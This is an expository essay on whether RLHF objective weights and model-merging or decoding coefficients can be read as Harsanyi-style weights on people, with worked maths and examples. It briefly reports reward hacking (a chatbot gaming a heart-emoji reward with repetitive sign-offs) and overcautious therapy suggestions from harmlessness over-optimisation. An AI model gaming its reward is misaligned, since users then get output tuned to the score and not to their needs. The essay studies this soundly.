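# Whether weights on reward models can stand in for weights on people

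## What a reward model is, and two readings of its coefficient

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements and then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has been a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Developers often want more than one quality in an assistant, so they may train a separate reward model for each, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then multiply each score by a coefficient and add the results.

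Weighted sums like this are older than machine learning. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by adding up how well each person fares, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group ranking that meets certain rationality conditions and respects unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The coefficients in RLHF apply to scores rather than to people, but researchers who tune language models sometimes describe them as a way to balance the preferences of different people. If that were literally true, the coefficients would be weights of Harsanyi's kind. Whether it is true depends on what the scores measure and whose judgements went into them.

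### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write down what makes a response good, so training usually starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and marks the preferred one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model at the AI company Anthropic and chose between two responses at each turn. The base dataset held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

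To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. For each recorded comparison, training computes the probability of the annotator's actual choice from the current scores and adjusts the network's parameters to raise it. After enough comparisons, the network can also score responses that nobody has judged. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps, so it doesn't change the predictions.

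Tuning the language model comes next. The model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pushed far enough, this process finds text that scores well without being any good. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded a chatbot at Meta for responses likely to attract a heart emoji, and found that too much of this reward produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out (with the constant turned round here), training looks for the model π that makes the following as large as possible on average over prompts:

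expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of responses have moved from it, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Practice varies. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary, while *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of chat models from Meta, reports that the penalty was useful for stability and for reducing the kind of gaming just described.

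The best possible π under this formula is each response's starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7, and with β = 0.5 by about 7.4. So the size of a score gap matters as well as which response scores higher, and it matters a great deal when several scores are added together.

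### Several scores, one sum

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual example of qualities that conflict. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for each separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which training then treated as the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, since a flat refusal is usually a safe answer to a dangerous request but a useless answer to an ordinary one. To fix this, Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on a mixture of both datasets. Even so, some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which the researchers attributed to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

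Meta instead trained two reward models for *Llama 2*, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Its example of a conflict between the two was detailed instructions for making a bomb, which could count as helpful but are unsafe. Specialising helped more on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%, than on safety comparisons, where the safety model picked it 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta then switched between the two scores rather than weighting them, so the design has no coefficients to interpret. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score everywhere else.

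The more usual design in research on multi-objective tuning is the weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y)

An objective is a quality of responses that a reward model scores. Each objective k has a reward model r_k and an objective weight w_k. The weights are normally non-negative and sum to one. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) describes w_k as the "relative importance of the k-th objective", and *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) uses nearly the same wording.

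Some invented numbers show the mechanism. A user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. Response A gives the figure and explains it, and scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. Response B declines and gives the number of a poison helpline, and scores 0 and 1.5. With equal weights of 0.5, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.75, so training favours B. With 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A gets 1.1 and B gets 0.45, and training favours A. A real case looks similar. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model tuned with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused a sexually explicit request outright, and a model tuned with 0.5 refused it too but offered a milder romantic scene instead. (That method works directly on comparisons and has no separate reward models, though its weights play the same part.)

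A prompt can even state the weights in words. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses a prompt template that puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's request and defines harmlessness as avoiding harmful, unsafe or unethical content. The 80% is hard to mistake for a share of the population when it is written this way. The instruction sets how much harmlessness matters but doesn't specify whose idea of harm applies.

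### Weights on people

The utilitarian sum has the same outward form:

W = Σ_i a_i u_i

Here u_i is the utility of person i, and a_i is the person weight, which is how much that utility counts in the total.

"Utility" in Harsanyi's theorem means von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility, which represents a person's preferences among gambles, not an amount of happiness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if those preferences are consistent in a few specific ways, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Suppose someone likes coffee best and water least, and is indifferent between tea for certain and a fair coin toss for coffee or water. Tea's utility is then exactly halfway between the other two. The utilities of water, tea and coffee could be 0, 0.5 and 1, or equally 10, 60 and 110, because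 the person's choices determine the ratios between the gaps but not the zero or the unit.

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's gain is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. VNM utility does not provide this, because Ann's choices fix only Ann's scale and Ben's choices fix only Ben's. If Ann gains two points and Ben loses one, we can't use this to decide what to do until someone decides how many of Ben's points equal one of Ann's. Adding utilities requires this decision, whether or not anyone makes it openly.

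Often the index i stands for a stakeholder group, a set of people who share a stake in how a system behaves and are treated by an analyst as one party. For example, the patients who use a medical chatbot are one group, and the doctors who deal with its advice are another. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) gives examples of groups that differ by gender, political views or marital status. Members of a group can disagree, and a group utility already hides some of that disagreement.

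Suppose the two sums were the same, with w_k just another name for a_i. Setting coefficients would then decide how much each person counts. The developer in the painkiller example who changed the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 would have made one party count more than twice as much as the other, and would owe the people given less weight the kind of justification owed for unequal votes. A developer could also make everyone count equally by setting the coefficients equal, and anyone could check this by reading a configuration file.

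### How researchers describe the weights

The wording in the literature suggests this reading. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) average the parameters of separately tuned models, with an interpolation coefficient λ_k for each, instead of adding rewards during training. They motivate this method by the diversity of "human opinions", citing disagreement over aesthetics, politics and fairness, and measure its success over all possible "user's preferences". They also hope it could help balance "parties' interests". Yet none of their reward models represents a party to a political dispute. Those for summaries score completeness and factuality. Those for the chat assistant all score answers for adequacy and differ in architecture and training procedure. The closest case is an image-generation experiment in which two reward models represent differences of taste, one trained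 on a standard set of rated images and the other on a mix of real-life and manga pictures. Even there, the researchers mainly report differences in the pictures, not in the people who rated them.

Later work follows the same pattern. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) opens with the problem of "balancing disparate human preferences" and then works with the dimensions helpful, harmless and truthful. *Preference Orchestrator* refers to conflicting "human preferences", but the dataset it defines records which response wins on each objective and not who made the judgement.

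Much of this is harmless shorthand, since people do prefer answers that are true and safe. But two qualities can conflict without any disagreement between people, as when one person asking about painkillers wants both full information and caution and feels torn between them.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, are more careful about whose weights these are. They observe that people differ in how much they care about each objective, and they represent each person's preferences by a vector of coefficients. Let B_ik be how much person i cares about objective k. Person i's reward is then Σ_k B_ik r_k, and a model set up for that person uses w_k = B_ik. This is a sensible account of personalisation, and it contains no weights on people, because each model follows one person's trade-off. If Ann and Ben must share a model, someone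 has to decide how much weight to give each person's trade-off. That weight is a_i, which does not appear in the formula.

The two readings do come close in one case. Xiong and Singh point out that when "each reward represents a group", the problem can be treated as multi-objective tuning. This is algebraically correct, because a weighted sum works the same way whatever its index runs over. If r_1 comes from one group's comparisons and r_2 from another's, w_k stands exactly where a_i would. Most of the reward models described so far, however, do not represent groups.

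Han and colleagues offer an in-between case. They trained their helpfulness and safety models on the judgements of expert annotators and a third model on the heart reactions of real users, and gave the three weights of 0.7, 0.3 and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the three scores were never added together for one response.) The third weight applies to one narrow signal of what users like, so it isn't the users' share of influence. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about companionship or at a friendly goodbye, and the same users presumably also want answers that are correct and safe.

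### Two gaps

There are therefore two obstacles to treating an objective weight as a person weight. The first is the unit of the scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as having "no natural scalarization", meaning no natural way to combine them into one number. Instead of adding them, its method maximises one objective and sets minimum levels for the rest. Bai and colleagues remark in passing that reward model scores are "not directly meaningful", and look at differences between scores instead. Differences are enough to rank responses on one objective, but adding two objectives also requires settling how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. The unit of each score reflects how predictably annotators choose, which may not match how much is at stake for anyone. In the painkiller example, multiplying every harmlessness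 score by four turns the result at weights of 0.7 and 0.3 back in favour of B (1.8 against 0.2), without any change to the coefficients.

The other gap is that there is no obvious way to pair each w_k with one a_i, because a person cares about several objectives and each objective matters to many people. The score also already combines people's preferences before a coefficient is applied to it. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators truly disagree, fitting one reward model to their choices amounts to aggregating their preferences. In an idealised setting with unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by how often a randomly drawn annotator would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule.

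An annotator's influence on r_k therefore seems to depend roughly on the share of comparisons he or she supplies. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, and some may be a real difference about what counts as helpful or harmful. If this pipeline contains anything like weights on people, Anthropic set them when it recruited annotators and divided up the work. Raising the coefficient on harmlessness from 0.3 to 0.5 gives the annotators' pooled verdict more weight but doesn't change each annotator's share of it.

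## What the coefficient controls in training, merging and decoding

A developer who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness can apply those numbers to the reward scores during training, to the parameters of models that have already finished training, or to the probabilities from which a model draws its next word. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model while it writes, uses all three methods as baselines. Researchers often carry the same numbers over from one method to another. *OrthAlign* (2025), for instance, describes merging models with the preference weights themselves as the coefficients, but numbers that are right for one method can be wrong for another.

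### Coefficients on rewards

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the coefficients are the objective weights w_k in the weighted sum of scores. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the best possible model for such a sum under a KL penalty of strength β:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( (1/β) Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y) )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The weights appear only as the ratio w_k/β, and the scale of each model's scores multiplies that ratio. If reward model k outputs r_k = s_k q_k, where q_k is the underlying judgement and s_k is the scale, the exponent becomes Σ_k (w_k s_k / β) q_k. Doubling the weight on harmlessness therefore has the same effect as doubling every harmlessness score, and halving β has the same effect as doubling all the weights.

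In the painkiller example, response A leads by 0.65 points at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by about 1.9 if β is 1 and by about 665 if β is 0.1. With the same objective weights, the first model produces A more often than B, and the second hardly ever produces B.

Suppose a second developer's harmlessness model is identical to the first's except that its scores are twice as large. Weights of about 0.82 and 0.18, with β at about 0.118, then produce exactly the model that the first developer gets from 0.7 and 0.3 with β at 0.1. Anyone comparing the two configuration files would conclude that the second developer cares much less about harmlessness. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't prevent this, because β can be adjusted to compensate.

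The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training doesn't reach. Some procedures also rescale the scores during training, which changes the effective weights again. Rame and colleagues point out that training on a weighted sum can give poor results even when the right coefficients are known, because the updates for different rewards conflict or the rewards vary on different scales. It also takes a lot of compute, since every new set of weights needs a new training run.

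### Coefficients on parameters

Rewarded soups, the method that Rame and colleagues propose, needs only one training run per reward. Each run starts from the same model and raises one r_k, which gives a list of parameters θ_k. The developer then averages the lists:

θ = Σ_k λ_k θ_k

Changing the interpolation coefficients λ_k gives a new model without further training. Averaging parameters can work here because the models share a starting point and stay fairly close to it, whereas it doesn't work for two networks trained separately from scratch. The researchers check whether the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores.

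Their main language experiment used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They varied λ to trace a Pareto front, the set of results in which neither score can rise without the other falling, and compared it with the front from a series of models trained on weighted sums. Merging needed only two training runs and came close to matching the much longer series. They measured hypervolume, which they define as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. (Many other papers define it the other way round.) On Reuters news articles, merging scored 0.367 and weighted training did somewhat better at 0.340. Merging was slightly ahead on Reddit posts, with 1.176 against 1.186.

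Merging did less well when the rewards conflicted. In an image-captioning experiment, tuning on the METEOR metric made results worse on the other metrics, and weighted training beat merging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. In image generation, results got worse when the researchers added a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards drive the models' parameters further apart, so the average suits neither reward. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) raises the same concern about experts that differ widely, which can merge into a model that does poorly on every objective. This limitation matters for merging the views of different people because, although rewards such as completeness and factuality are usually compatible, two groups in a real dispute may want opposite things from the same prompt.

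### Converting one coefficient into the other

Suppose a developer knows the objective weights w_k and wants the λ_k that serve them best. Rame and colleagues solve this for a simplified case. Let r_k(θ) be the average score of a model with parameters θ. Close to its highest point, a smooth function looks roughly like an upside-down bowl:

r_k(θ) = r_k(θ_k) − η_k ‖θ − θ_k‖²

Here ‖θ − θ_k‖ is the distance from the model that does best on reward k, and η_k is the curvature, which says how quickly the score falls as the parameters move away. The weighted sum Σ_k w_k r_k(θ) is highest where its slope is zero:

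Σ_k w_k η_k (θ − θ_k) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = Σ_k w_k η_k θ_k / Σ_j w_j η_j

This is an average of the separate models, with coefficients

λ_k = w_k η_k / Σ_j w_j η_j, or in short λ_k ∝ w_k η_k.

Take two rewards with curvatures η = (1, 4). If the objective weights are equal, the products w_k η_k are 0.5 and 2, so the best interpolation coefficients are λ = (0.2, 0.8). To check this, put the first model at 0 on a line and the second at 1. Halfway between them, the first reward has lost 0.25 points and the second has lost 1, for a total of 1.25. At 0.8, the losses are 0.64 and 0.16, for a total of 0.8. The best point is closer to the second model because the second reward falls faster with distance.

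The same calculation also gives the objective weights for which a given merge is best. If a developer averages the two models equally, those weights are proportional to λ_k/η_k, which is 0.5 for the first reward and 0.125 for the second. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the equal average corresponds to weighting the first reward four times as heavily as the second.

Real networks don't have one curvature per reward, since some parameters affect a score much more than others. For two rewards whose curvature varies from parameter to parameter, under a further simplifying assumption, Rame and colleagues show that the best single coefficient on the second model is

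λ_2 = w_2 Δ_2 / (w_1 Δ_1 + w_2 Δ_2)

Δ_1 is the range r_1(θ_1) − r_1(θ_2), which is how much the first reward falls when the other model replaces its own specialised model. Δ_2 is the same fall for the second reward, r_2(θ_2) − r_2(θ_1). This version is easier to use because a developer can measure both ranges by scoring both models on both rewards. If helpfulness would fall by 3 points and harmlessness by 1, equal objective weights give a coefficient of 0.25 on the harmlessness model. Within this approximation, λ equals w at equal weights only if the two ranges are equal.

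Even the best λ may not produce the best model, because the same coefficient applies to every parameter. The researchers bound the resulting loss in reward using M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any parameter. There is no loss when M is 1. With equal weights and equal ranges, the bound is about 3% of the range when M is 2 and about 17% when M is 10.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. For image captions, Rame and colleagues found that setting λ = w was close to optimal. But Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases the best model isn't among the averages, and they call the relation between w and the best λ "intricate". One of their examples involves an attention layer, a standard component of language models, in which the network multiplies two matrices together. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product and the model's behaviour unchanged,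 but averaging the altered model with another one can give a much worse result.

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab et al., 2026) measured how much score is lost by setting λ = w on a newer model, LLaMA-2-7B. For each prompt, it tried many values of λ and kept the one with the highest weighted score. The selected values scored up to 13.1% higher than λ = w on a task that balances helpfulness against safety, and up to 24.7% higher on summaries. Not all of this gap comes from confusing the two coefficients. The comparison allows a different λ for every prompt, which no fixed setting could match, and picking the best of many outputs probably favors some that scored well by luck. Even with all the weight on helpfulness, when there is no trade-off to convert from w into λ, the gain on the helpfulness and safety task was 6.4%.

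Their own method replaces the single λ with separate coefficients for each layer of the model, which a small network sets based on the text so far. The user's objective weights only determine which of several such networks is used.

### Coefficients on output probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. Shi and colleagues combine specialised models at this stage, in a method called multi-objective decoding. It leaves the parameters alone and multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight:

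π(y | x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y | x)^(w_k)

The reason for multiplying follows from the formula for the KL penalty. If π_k is the best possible model for reward k, it is proportional to π₀ · e^(r_k/β). Raising each of these to the power w_k and multiplying them gives

π₀^(Σ_k w_k) · exp( (1/β) Σ_k w_k r_k )

If the weights sum to one, the first factor is π₀, and the expression is the ideal model for the weighted sum of rewards. The coefficient is then the same w_k as in training and needs no conversion through curvatures or ranges.

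When either model gives a word a very low probability, multiplication reduces that word's chance more sharply than ordinary averaging does. Suppose the painkiller answer could begin with either of two words, one leading into the dose and the other into a refusal. The helpfulness model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the harmlessness model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. An ordinary average would give the first word a probability of about 46%, while multiplying with equal exponents would give it about 23%.

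The equivalence with training depends on several conditions. All the models must have the same β. If they don't, the effective weight on reward k is w_k/β_k, so equal exponents on a model trained with β = 0.1 and another trained with β = 0.2 weight the first reward twice as heavily as the second. If the weights don't sum to one, the product must also include the starting model, with exponent 1 − Σ_k w_k. The derivation also assumes that each model has reached its optimum, though Shi and colleagues show that small shortfalls cause only limited losses as long as the models stay close to the starting one. The formula is exact for whole responses, but their method approximates it by choosing one token at a time. Xiong and Singh note that the derivation fails if the combined reward is not a weighted sum.

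Shi and colleagues also applied the method outside these conditions, to three open models tuned for coding, safety and general quality. With weights of about a third each, the combination scored below all three components on a coding test (21.95, against 41.68, 26.2 and 27.4) but above all three on a reasoning test (55.74). Increasing the coding model's weight to 0.75 raised the coding score to 45.12. A weight of one third evidently doesn't guarantee a third, or any other fixed share, of the available performance.

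### How the methods compare

Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that decoding produced 12.8% more overall reward than merging for an assistant balancing helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with equal weights. Decoding did worse than weighted training on the trade-off between harmlessness and humour.

The comparison by Kong and colleagues two years later was more favourable to merging. On the helpfulness and safety task, merging and decoding produced much the same trade-off curve between the two specialised models, and merging was the strongest method overall after the team's own. On summaries, most methods produced similar trade-off curves. For the three-objective assistant, weighted training covered the widest range of trade-offs but broke down where harmlessness was highest. These rankings are provisional because the team ran only merging and its own method with three random seeds, ran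 every other method once, and scored results mainly with the reward models that had guided the training.

The evidence so far doesn't show that decoding is generally better than merging. Merging produces one ordinary model that takes little compute to run, but its coefficients need translating or tuning. Rame and colleagues recommend trying several values of λ and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples. Decoding keeps the meaning of w but requires running every specialised model at once. Weighted training makes sense when one set of weights is adequate for everybody and the developer can afford the training run.

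### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A trade-off is efficient if no available alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Depending on the shape of the available set, there may be efficient trade-offs that no choice of weights leads to. Suppose there are three models with average scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the weights sum to 1. The third model is efficient, since each of the others is worse on one objective. But no weights give it the highest weighted sum, because its sum is always 4 and the better of the other two always gets at least 5. If its scores were (6, 6), it would win for any weight on the first objective between 0.4 and 0.6.

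In general, if the set of available results is convex, every efficient result has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights, though it may tie with others. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its results. When the front has a dent, as with (4, 4), maximizing a weighted sum misses the results inside the dent.

In theory, if a language model could assign any probabilities at all, the set of average scores it could reach would be convex. It could mix two behaviours by giving each some probability, and its average scores would be the corresponding mixture of theirs. The set stays convex under a cap on the KL divergence, because a mixture of two models within the cap is also within it. Real methods search a much smaller set, such as the models that one network can represent or the averages of two parameter lists, and the boundary of that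 set can curve inward. Kong and colleagues designed their method partly to reach results on those inward curves, by comparing whole sets of scores rather than weighted sums.

A developer could bridge a dent by choosing at random between the (10, 0) and (0, 10) models for each conversation. The average would be (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. But every answer would fail completely on one objective, and many users might prefer the consistent (4, 4). The weighted sum doesn't reflect that preference because it depends only on the average scores. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism about single responses, and transforms the scores before adding them so that very low ones count for more.

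Even a reachable trade-off can be hard to find. In the three-model example, moving the weight on the first objective from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best choice from one extreme to the other. A KL penalty makes the switch gradual, and a larger β makes it more gradual. Xiong and Singh's objection that linear weighting rules out policies that favour the worst-scoring objective is too strong for a convex set of achievable results, where some weights do pick out the result with the highest minimum score. But the developer would need to know the shape of the set to find those weights, which may change whenever the model or the prompts change.

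### Neither coefficient is a weight on a person

The coefficients can take values that would make little sense as weights on people. Shi and colleagues steered a model towards harmful text by decoding with a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness. The harmlessness score fell to −14.88, compared with −8.26 when all the weight was on helpfulness. A weight of −4 on a person would mean treating everything that benefits that person as a loss to the group.

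Even positive weights on reward models can't always be read as weights on people. Suppose Ann supplies all the comparisons for one reward model and Ben supplies all the comparisons for another, so each reward belongs to one person. A developer trains a model on each reward and averages the parameters with λ = (0.5, 0.5). If the curvatures are 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben, the result is the best model for weights of 0.8 on Ann's reward and 0.2 on Ben's. The same model therefore looks like equal treatment if we go by the merging weights, but like favouritism towards Ann if we go by the reward weights.

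But Ben's curvature might be 4 only because his reward model scores on a larger scale. If his scores are divided by four, both curvatures are 1, and the same averaged model is the best one for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The model hasn't changed, and neither has what it does for either of them. Whether it treats them equally depends on an interpersonal comparison, which neither λ nor w provides.

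## Harsanyi's theorem and the weight on a person

The coefficients in Harsanyi's theorem apply to people, but the theorem establishes only that the group ranking is a weighted sum. It doesn't determine the weights, so, like λ and w, it doesn't provide a comparison between Ann and Ben.

### The premises

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a fixed group of people and a set of social outcomes, each of which specifies what happens to everyone. He also considered gambles, which could lead to any of several outcomes with known probabilities. Someone, whom economists often call the observer, ranks the outcomes and gambles from a moral point of view, and this ranking is the group ranking in the theorem.

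Harsanyi assumed that each person's own preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies strictly between A and C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.
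- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, when the other 70% is the same in both cases.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms has a VNM utility function, which ranks gambles by their expected utility. Harsanyi required the observer's ranking to satisfy the same axioms, so the observer also has a VNM utility function, u_0.

The last premise is a Pareto condition, which links the observer's preferences to the group's. In the form Harsanyi used in 1955, the observer must be indifferent between two gambles whenever every member of the group is. The observer therefore can't value anything that makes no difference to any member, such as saving a remote landscape that nobody in the group cares about.

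From these premises it follows that

u_0(x) = Σ_i a_i u_i(x) + c

The constant c shifts the zero of the observer's scale and never affects which option is better.

### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-person case by dividing fruit between two people. The drinks from the earlier example work just as well. Suppose Ann and Ben get one drink each, any combination is possible, and each cares only about their own drink. Both like coffee best and water least, so let each have a utility of 1 for coffee and 0 for water. Ann's utility for tea is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.8. The pair (tea, water) means that Ann gets tea and Ben gets water.

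We also set the zero and unit of the observer's scale by letting u_0 be 0 for (water, water) and 1 for (coffee, coffee). Let a_1 be the observer's utility for (coffee, water) and a_2 the observer's utility for (water, coffee). We want to find the observer's utility for (tea, tea).

Ann is indifferent between tea and a coin toss for coffee or water. If Ben gets water in either case, he is indifferent as well. By the Pareto condition, the observer must then be indifferent between (tea, water) and an even chance of (coffee, water) or (water, water). That gamble has an expected utility of 0.5a_1, so u_0(tea, water) = 0.5a_1. The same reasoning for Ben gives u_0(water, tea) = 0.8a_2.

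Now compare two coin tosses. One gives (tea, tea) on heads and (water, water) on tails. The other gives (tea, water) on heads and (water, tea) on tails. In both, Ann has an even chance of tea or water, and so does Ben. Since neither has a preference between the tosses, the observer can't have one:

0.5 · u_0(tea, tea) + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 · 0.5a_1 + 0.5 · 0.8a_2

Doubling both sides gives u_0(tea, tea) = 0.5a_1 + 0.8a_2, which is the weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities for tea.

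For larger groups, the Pareto condition makes u_0 depend only on the list of individual utilities, since everyone is indifferent between two gambles with the same list. Mixing two gambles averages each person's utility and also u_0. A function that preserves averages must be linear plus a constant, so u_0 = Σ a_i u_i + c.

Egalitarians may reject the comparison of the two coin tosses and prefer the first, because Ann and Ben always end up with the same drink in it, while exactly one of them gets tea in the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers and economists who would apply the Pareto condition only when no uncertainty is involved. Others reject independence for the observer. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, recounts an objection that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. Suppose there is one prize, and giving it to Ann would be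 exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, although the toss seems fairer.

### When the weights are positive and unique

Indifference alone doesn't guarantee positive weights. An observer with u_0 = u_1 − u_2 would treat every benefit to Ben as a loss, yet would still be indifferent whenever Ann and Ben both were. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that a stronger condition, Strong Pareto, does guarantee them. If everyone ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the observer must too, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the observer must rank it strictly higher. Giving Ben coffee instead of water, with no change for Ann, must then be an improvement, so a_2 has to be positive.

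The weights may also not be unique. Suppose a third person, Cat, has a utility for every outcome that is exactly halfway between Ann's and Ben's. Weights of one third each then produce the same u_0 as weights of one half on Ann, one half on Ben and zero on Cat, or a weight of one on Cat and zero on the others. An observer who counted all three equally would therefore make the same choices as one who ignored Cat or one who considered only Cat. Even if we knew the observer's complete ranking, we could not determine which description is right.

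A condition called Independent Prospects excludes such cases. It requires that for each person there are two gambles such that the person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Ann and Ben meet it because Ann's drink can change while Ben's stays the same. Cat doesn't, because any change that leaves Ann and Ben indifferent leaves her indifferent too. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) states the theorem with both Strong Pareto and Independent Prospects, which together make the weights positive and unique for any given choice of utility scales.

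### A weight needs a unit

The restriction to a given choice of scales matters because the axioms allow many scales. Suppose the observer gives Ann and Ben a weight of 0.5 each and has to choose between X and Y. An analyst then multiplies Ben's utilities by 10, although his preferences have not changed.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility, u_1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's utility, u_2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
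| Ben's utility on the new scale, 10u_2 | 10 | 20 |
| Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.05 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Dividing Ben's weight by 10 cancels the change of scale, so the observer still chooses X. Ann's weight is now ten times Ben's, although the observer treats them both as before. If the analyst instead keeps the equal weights of 0.5, they now describe a different observer, who chooses Y. So a_2 is meaningful only when the unit of u_2 is stated.

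For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish that people count equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that one can always choose scales with the weights built in, so that the observer's ranking becomes a plain sum. This works even for an observer who strongly favours Ann, with weights of 0.99 for her and 0.01 for Ben on the scales where water is 0 and coffee is 1. If we shrink Ann's utilities to 99% of their size and Ben's to 1%, the observer maximises an unweighted total, but would still replace Ben's coffee with water to move Ann from water to tea.

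Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, objects to reaching equal weights by rescaling in this way, since none of the premises justifies it. It is more transparent to add a premise, anonymity, which requires that exchanging Ann's and Ben's utilities leaves an outcome equally good. If utilities of (1, 0) are as good as (0, 1), then a_1 must equal a_2. But anonymity is attractive only if a utility of 1 already means the same for Ann as for Ben, so it presupposes that someone has chosen the units well.

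The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection in 1986. Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of preferences as given. If Ben's taste in drinks changed, applying the theorem again could produce different weights for the same two people, whereas a utilitarian would keep the weights fixed. Mongin answers this with a version of the theorem that covers every possible set of VNM utilities. It adds the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Each person's weight then stays the same across all the sets, though different people can still have different weights.

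Mongin also identifies the kind of interpersonal comparison that the sum requires. If the observer's ranking depends only on utilities, the independence axiom for the observer is equivalent to unit comparability, which means that the ranking stays the same when we multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number and add a different constant for each person. The constants make no difference because a ranking by sums depends on people's gains and losses, not on who is worse off.

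Someone who distrusts all such comparisons might also require the ranking to stay the same when we rescale each person's utilities separately. Mongin proves that, under otherwise similar conditions, this leaves only dictatorship, in which the observer follows one person's strict preferences whatever the others want. An observer who wants to take more than one person into account must therefore make comparisons of some kind.

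### The impartial observer

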